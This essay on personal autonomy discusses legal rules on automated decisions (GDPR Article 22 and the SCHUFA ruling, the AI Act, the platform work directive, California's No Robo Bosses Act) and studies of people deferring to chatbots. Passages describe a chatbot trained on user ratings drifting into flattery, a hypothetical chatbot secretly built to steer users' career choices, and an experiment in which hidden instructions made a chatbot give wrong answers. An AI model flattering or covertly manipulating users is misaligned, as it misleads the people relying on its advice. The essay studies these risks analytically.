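Diane Pretty, a British woman with motor neurone disease, was paralysed from the neck down but could think clearly. She wanted her husband to help her die, but prosecutors refused to promise not to charge him. In the terms ethicists use for long-term care, she had decisional autonomy but lacked executional autonomy, the ability to carry out her decision. The criminal law prohibited anyone from helping her do so.

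In *Pretty v. United Kingdom* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights considered Diane Pretty's challenge to Britain's ban on assisted suicide under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The Court called personal autonomy "an important principle" for interpreting that article, and was not prepared to rule out that the ban interfered with her rights. She still lost, because a state may interfere with private life if this is necessary for certain purposes, such as protecting other people, and the judges accepted that Britain could keep a general ban to protect the vulnerable.

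Pretty might have lost in the United States too, but for a different reason. American judges first ask whether a choice is on a short list of protected choices, which *Dobbs* made harder to add to. European judges more readily accept that a choice concerns private life, and then ask whether the state had a good enough reason to limit it. That approach suits automated decisions better, since few of them concern marriage or children. In 2020, for example, a court in The Hague relied on Article 8 to stop the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. The court found the system too hard to understand or check.

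Article 8 also applies to private employers indirectly, because states sometimes have a duty to protect people from one another. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a private company had read an employee's messages and dismissed him for using a work account for personal chats. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated Article 8 because its courts had not properly examined, among other things, whether the company had warned him about the monitoring. An employee dismissed because of a secret score could try a similar argument, but he would be suing his government years later, after losing in his own country's courts.

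### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, is more direct. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job would normally qualify. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

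The word "solely" has long been a concern, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, from Cloisters, a London barristers' chambers. If any human involvement exempted a decision from Article 22's ban on solely automated decisions, a company could avoid the ban by paying someone to click "approve."

The EU's highest court dealt with much of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in court as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information. OQ wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the lenders made the decisions.

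The Court of Justice of the EU rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, explains two reasons for this reading. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases." Applicants would also lose protection if the score were only preparation for a decision, because the lender would have to explain a score it did not understand and the agency that understood it could say it had made no decision.

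Article 22 therefore still applied to SCHUFA, even though bank staff were involved. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, any people who took part in the process were following the scores for almost all credit decisions. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break the law even if no customer has objected.

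This test depends on how much an output influences decisions in practice, which is easy to measure badly. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and 100 of them have low scores. Loan officers refuse 98 of those 100. They also refuse 300 of the 900 people with good scores, for other reasons such as unstable work. The bank could truthfully report that its staff departed from the score in 302 cases, or about 30 percent. On the Court's reasoning, that figure matters less than the 98 percent refusal rate among people with low scores, even though it suggests that staff relied heavily on their own judgement.

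Even the 98 percent doesn't prove that the officers drew strongly on the score, because they might have refused the same people without it. The bank could test this by hiding the scores from some randomly chosen officers. If those officers still refused 95 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, the score would be having little effect. If they refused only 50, it would be changing the outcome for nearly half of the group. The Court did not require such an experiment or set a percentage at which influence becomes strong.

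The ruling also makes SCHUFA responsible for how lenders use its scores, which it doesn't control. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the credit agency must comply with Article 22, not just the lender. But an agency could sell the same score to two banks, one of which treats it as final while the other examines each application thoroughly. The score would then be a decision at the first bank and only information at the second. That seems right, because what matters to the applicant is whether anyone would have listened to her. But it means agencies need to find out how their customers use the scores.

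The Court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the law firm Michalsons. It did not settle whether SCHUFA had broken the law. In a 2025 case about a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month, the same Court said that a company need not hand over its algorithm to explain a decision. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to what Vaassen thinks people need to plan their lives.

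Article 22 protects the borrower but gives the loan officer no rights. If a European hospital required its nurses to act on every sepsis alert, that requirement would be good evidence that the alert itself was the decision. But only the patient could complain under Article 22, and one blood test prompted by an alert might not affect him significantly enough for the article to apply.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

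Article 22 has not changed since the SCHUFA judgment, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft from the body that represents the member states' governments. The proposed wording would clarify that solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met." It would also help companies argue that automation is necessary for a contract, since they could automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

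An online lender, for example, could hire people to assess applications, so a rejected applicant can currently argue that automatic refusal was convenient but not necessary. Under the proposal she would lose that argument, and her main remaining protection would be a human review that she has to request afterwards.

The February draft deleted the change, and EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A second draft in April restored part of the change. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that draft, Article 22 would remain a prohibition with limited exemptions, but a recital would adopt the Commission's looser view of when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Recitals explain a law and aren't binding by themselves, but judges use them when the text is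 unclear.

The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and expect the European Parliament to settle its own in February 2027, according to an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Companies have to follow the old Article 22 until the institutions agree on a final text.

### The overseer in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other side of the desk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to:

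- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 generally also requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

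Subías-Beltrán and her co-authors distinguish forced over-reliance, in which people are compelled to depend on a system, from passive over-reliance, in which they trust it too much or don't bother to intervene. Article 14 is better suited to the passive kind, but awareness may not be a strong remedy even for that. In the Pakistani trial, planted errors misled physicians who had been trained in AI. Article 14 does allow developers to build displays that mark doubtful outputs.

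Article 14 does less about forced over-reliance, because it regulates the design of the system. The software at UC Davis might well have satisfied it, and an override button would not have changed the rule that Beebe thought she had to follow. A separate article of the Act helps somewhat by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that punished every override would find it hard to claim that it had given its overseers authority. But neither article expressly forbids retaliation against an overseer, as the American bills on health workers' overrides would have done.

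These duties also will not apply for some time. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Omnibus package* (February 2026) noted that they were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. According to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert, an amendment postponing them came into force six days before that date. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, which would probably include much hospital software.

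### Britain, delivery apps and robot bosses

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement." To judge whether involvement is meaningful, a company must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. This test is sensible because, much as under the SCHUFA judgment, having a person merely click "approve" isn't enough. But since February 2026, British companies have generally been allowed to make solely automated decisions that don't rely on sensitive data, such as health records, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let her make her case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

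The EU's platform work directive of 2024 is stricter but covers only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. A human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account or contract. Platforms must give their overseers the authority to override automated decisions, and must not dismiss or otherwise punish them for doing their job. A worker can demand written reasons and a review. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

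California's No Robo Bosses Act bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline employees (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. If a system is primarily responsible for such a decision, a person must review it and corroborate it with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the employee's work. The employee must also receive written notice, information about the data the system used, and the name of someone who can explain the decision.

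Requiring corroboration is better than requiring review alone, because it gives the reviewer something to compare with the score, as staff at the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline had. The requirement will achieve less if the manager saw the score before writing the evaluation, since the evaluation may then only repeat the score.

Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the bill in 2025, objecting that its requirement to warn workers in advance was too broad. The new version dropped that requirement. It also dropped protection for gig workers, which Uber and Lyft had opposed. This Californian law therefore doesn't protect platform workers, whereas in the EU they have some of the strongest protection.

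### No human, a powerless human or no remedy

The differences are easiest to see in a single case. Suppose a delivery company's software gives a courier a low rating and recommends ending his contract. His supervisor knows he spent part of the month in hospital and thinks the rating is unfair. She approves the dismissal anyway because the company reprimands supervisors who reject recommendations. Nearly every courier with a low rating loses his job. The table treats each law as already in force where the courier works.

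| Law | What it treats as the harm | What the courier could get |
|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | The state takes over a protected personal choice | Nothing, because the company is private |
| Article 8 | An unjustified interference with private life | Possibly a claim against his government, if its courts failed to protect him |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | No human in practice | A ban on the dismissal, unless an exception applies |
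| Britain's 2025 Act | No meaningful human, and no remedy | A human review and a chance to contest the dismissal |
| AI Act Article 14 | A human who can't or doesn't question the output | No remedy of his own under this article |
| Platform work directive | All three: no human, a powerless human, no remedy | A human decision, written reasons, a review, and correction or compensation if his rights were violated |
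| No Robo Bosses Act | No human, or no evidence beyond the output | Corroboration and an explanation if he is an employee, but nothing if he is a gig worker |

A company can easily add a supervisor to make an automated decision look like a human one, and the SCHUFA judgment is valuable because it lets a court treat the decision as automated anyway. But the usual remedy for an automated decision is a human review on request. If the courier asks for one under Article 22 or the British Act, his case may go to another supervisor who fears the same reprimand and, like the first, doesn't judge it independently.

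Of the European laws in the table, only the platform work directive expressly addresses this. It protects the overseer from punishment, mainly for the courier's sake. The justices in *Whalen* similarly held that a doctor's claim to independence was no stronger than the patient's. An overseer whose disagreement made no difference to any courier would struggle to find a law on either continent that protected her judgement for its own sake.

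## Can people lose autonomy to AI advice that nobody makes them take?

The supervisor who approves a courier's dismissal to avoid a reprimand knows who is putting pressure on her. Suppose she goes home, asks a chatbot how to answer a hurtful message from her brother, and sends the reply it drafts without changing a word. No rule or penalty made her do this, and she could have closed the window at any point. Nobody has coerced her on either Nozick's or Wertheimer's account of coercion. If she has lost any autonomy, scholars have suggested other ways it could have happened, including hidden influence, personalised nudging and a habit, formed gradually, of letting the system decide.

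### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decision that exploits a weakness in how she decides. The influence is hidden if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking herself why she chose as she did. This definition is narrower than Faden and Beauchamp's. It covers a psychiatrist whose adverts appear only to people suspected of having depression, at the hours when they probably feel worst. The Uber app may also fit, because it reminded drivers who tried to log off how close they were to an earnings goal, though many probably recognised the tactic.

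John Christman's two conditions for autonomy are competence and authenticity, and hidden influence threatens both. A person can't deliberate properly about an influence she hasn't noticed, and she may act for reasons she never endorsed. Susser and colleagues think hidden influence harms her even if the manipulator means well and she becomes healthier as a result, because she no longer understands her own behaviour. They accept that the benefit could occasionally outweigh the harm.

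Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which reminds users of their goals and points out where social expectations may have influenced them. Cordula, a keen user, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon instead. She endorses these changes on reflection, but Klenk and Hancock think the app has manipulated her. The example isn't convincing, because the app seems to do openly what Cordula wanted, and Susser and colleagues don't count open influence as manipulation. Klenk and Hancock argue more convincingly that researchers need evidence to show that a technology reduces autonomy and can't establish this by definition.

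The definition also fits chatbots awkwardly, because it requires intention. A company that trains a chatbot partly on users' ratings may end up with one that flatters them, although nobody at the company meant to exploit their vanity. Under this definition, nobody would have manipulated the users, even though they would get the same bad advice as if someone had planned the flattery.

### Nudges that adjust to the user

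A nudge steers people by changing the setting in which they choose, as when a cafeteria puts the salad at eye level for every customer. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, named the online version, in which software arranges the options for one person and keeps rearranging them in response to what she does. The techniques the paper examines leave the decision with the user but direct her attention where the designer wants it.

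Suppose a job site detects that a user clicks on well-paid jobs late at night and starts to show her little else at that hour. She can still search for anything. If she never learns that the site has left out part-time work, she lacks an adequate understanding of her options. If she comes to care mostly about pay because the site keeps showing her well-paid jobs, the problem is authenticity, as Prunkl warns.

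Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain why recommender systems, which pick out videos, news or products for each user, can easily misjudge their users. These systems learn from clicks, ratings and viewing time. When someone takes a suggestion, the system treats her choice as further evidence of what she likes, even though its suggestion helped produce that choice. It may also fail to distinguish what interests her from what she can't stop watching.

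### Letting the system decide

People could also lose autonomy to a system that hides nothing and gives good advice. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines an AI that knows better than people which jobs they should take and whom they should date, and that acts in their best interests. Deciding for themselves and getting worse results would then seem illogical, so people would hand over more and more decisions and gradually lose the skill of making them. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who can't make them in her own interests.

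Krook calls the loss of autonomy a harm "for which no reward can adequately compensate." That seems too strong, since people often give up small decisions gladly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make a more useful distinction in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Someone with GPS loses nothing important by forgetting how to navigate by the stars. Losing a skill matters when a person needs it to see her situation accurately, to judge what she values or to act on those values.

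The conservatorship comparison is also imperfect, because a chatbot's user can stop using it whenever she likes. But if Krook is right about skills, stopping will be harder the longer she has relied on it. The condition of autonomy at risk is competence, and losing it this way is a gradual form of what Laitinen and Sahlgren call cognitive heteronomy.

A gradual loss of autonomy is hard to see in any single chatbot reply. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes situations in which a user's decisions "migrate to the system," and argues that the harm lies in how the relationship develops over time. Every answer may be warm and sensible while the user makes fewer decisions of her own.

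### Puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people adopt answers from a chatbot they are free to ignore. They distinguish "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, from "cognitive offloading", using a tool to help one's own reasoning. Participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

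In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, and 238 of them had a ChatGPT window beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, each with a short explanation.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which people consulted it | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Of those, puzzles on which they followed it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
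| Correct answers on all puzzles, consulted or not | 71.0% | 31.5% |

People with no chatbot got 45.8 percent right.

The 79.8 percent overstates how much good judgement people gave up, because people often give the same wrong answers as the chatbot unaided. Access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the puzzles, and people consulted it on 52.8 percent of them. If they answered the rest as they would have without it, the drop on the puzzles where they consulted it was about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). So in every 100 cases where people consulted a faulty chatbot, they followed it in about 80 but on balance lost only about 27 right answers. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

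Participants who knew that ChatGPT is usually good at such puzzles also had a sound reason to trust it, since they didn't know about the hidden instructions. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person.

Their third experiment is more worrying. About half of its 450 online participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group. They still followed the chatbot more than half the time when it was wrong, even though the feedback exposed its mistakes. Since the money and the feedback came together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

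The chatbot also made people more confident, and people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check where it came from. In the first experiment, those who had the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 percent on average, against 65.3 percent for those without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

Over all three experiments, when people consulted a faulty chatbot, they adopted its answer 73.2 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. Because they inferred surrender from the final answer, the count includes both people who copied the answer without reading the explanation and people who studied the explanation and found it convincing. A puzzle about the price of a ball also has nothing to do with anyone's values, so the experiments bear on competence and hardly at all on authenticity.

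### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues studied advice about people's own lives. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models rate the conversations for three risks: the user forming false beliefs, adopting value judgements that weren't hers, and acting against her own values. The first risk concerns what Faden and Beauchamp call understanding, and the other two concern authenticity.

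For actions, the scale runs from "none," where Claude helps someone clarify her goals, to "severe," where she hands Claude many decisions in different parts of her life. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 percent of conversations about software.

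These figures measure risk, but the researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user returning to the conversation to say that she regretted a message. They found signs of actions against the user's own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. Many of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. The published summaries, which don't quote users exactly, include "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Both remarks clearly describe what Christman means by alienation from one's own act.

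The true number is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to go back and tell the chatbot. The ratings are also rough. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human raters', but the scale has only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a user who accepted a verdict had spent a month thinking about the question first, or whether she asked for verdicts every day.

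Users' ratings are a poor substitute for that information. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was well below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values. People can like advice when they get it and later disown what it led them to do, so a company that trains its chatbot to please users in the moment may not help them act on their own values.

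### A friend's advice

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola ask whether recommendations threaten autonomy or are only the online equivalent of word of mouth. They point out that no plausible theory of autonomy requires a person to be free of outside influence. Friends, teachers and social norms affect nearly everything people want, and people can still endorse the result. A recommender that removes irrelevant options may help an overwhelmed user act on her own interests. Bonicalzi and colleagues still think a system threatens autonomy when it overrides what users want or exploits their weaknesses, and they note that most recommenders serve somebody else's interests, such as a seller's.

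Bonicalzi and colleagues add that an experienced user who ignores a misleading advert keeps her autonomy, although the people who designed the advert to trick her have still failed to respect her autonomy.

A sceptic can add that people can easily refuse AI advice, and that some do. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or not at all. The users who regretted their messages to relatives could have deleted the drafts.

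But people can easily refuse advice only if it occurs to them to refuse. Sharma and colleagues describe users who asked Claude about almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. These users were free to decide alone, but telling them so would probably have changed very little.

This reply can go too far. A lifelong vegetarian doesn't consider ordering the steak, and nobody thinks she has lost control of her diet. She would stand by her habit if she thought about it. Susser and colleagues likewise require only that a person could reflect on her motives and endorse them, not that she do so each time. So someone who never thinks of refusing advice has not necessarily lost autonomy. It matters much more whether she would approve of her reliance if she noticed it, and whether she would notice if the advice got worse.

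### Whether to leave a job

Suppose an accountant is thinking of leaving her firm and asks a chatbot for reasons to stay and to leave. It mentions her pension, her long commute, and the chance that her work will be just as dull elsewhere. She thinks about these for a week and resigns. Her decision is about as autonomous as decisions get. Klenk and Hancock use a similar case, in which someone choosing a demanding career acts autonomously if she can feel the pull of the reasons for and against it. But the chatbot's maker could still be manipulating the accountant, for example if it earned money from recruiters and had secretly designed the chatbot to play down reasons for staying.

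Now suppose she asks only for a verdict. The chatbot answers that she should leave, and she does. Sharma and colleagues' scale would probably rate this conversation as mild or moderate, depending on how much of the decision she handed over. Shaw and Nave's method couldn't score it, because there is no correct answer to compare with hers. She may have gone over the arguments many times and wanted something to end her hesitation, as other people toss a coin. In that case she has made a considered choice to defer, and she can explain it.

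Her reason is weaker if she thinks the chatbot judges better than she does. She can't check its record on questions like this one, since nobody knows how her life would have gone at the old firm. She might also prefer to make this decision herself, even if she would choose less well. Many people would rather choose their own career, though some would be relieved not to. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants his own judgement to settle "what career to follow, where to work, how to live." Raz would agree, but neither view implies that she loses autonomy by asking for a verdict once.

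In the last version, she has asked the chatbot about every decision for a year, first about emails and then about meals, arguments and money too. She asks about the job because she now asks about everything, and she resigns the same afternoon. If someone showed her a list of the year's questions, she would be appalled. Even if the advice was excellent and nobody hid anything from her or meant her harm, she fails Christman's authenticity test, because she would feel alienated from the habit that produced her decision. She may also be losing competence, if she can no longer make such a decision without the chatbot.

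If she had spent the year doing whatever her sister told her, and would be appalled to realise it, she would have lost autonomy to her sister. So the comparison with a friend doesn't show that she kept her autonomy in this version of the case. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife troubles philosophers for a related reason, although she approves of her own deference. The sceptic is right that AI advice is not a new kind of threat, but a chatbot is available all day and can answer every question without getting tired, changing the subject or asking why it is being consulted about something as minor as lunch, as a sister would.

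The accountant might have typed the same words whether she wanted a tie-breaker or was acting out of habit, so a researcher who saw only that conversation could not tell which it was. To find out, he would have to follow her for months, show her what she had delegated, and ask which decisions she wished she had made herself. Sharma and colleagues call for interviews and for studies that cover many conversations with the same user.

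For the same reason, it is hard to say how a chatbot should respond when someone asks for a verdict. In one of their tests, Sharma and colleagues used an AI grader that generally counted a direct answer to a question about values as disempowering, but sometimes passed identical advice if the reply added a phrase such as "but you know best." An accountant who deliberately wanted a tie-breaker could reasonably find a refusal paternalistic, and one asking out of habit would probably ignore the extra phrase. An occasional check-in, which Sharma and colleagues suggest, might help her more, especially if it told her how many decisions she had handed over that month. But the company would need a detailed record of her choices and worries, and Susser and colleagues want to limit such records because a manipulator could use them to find a person's weaknesses.
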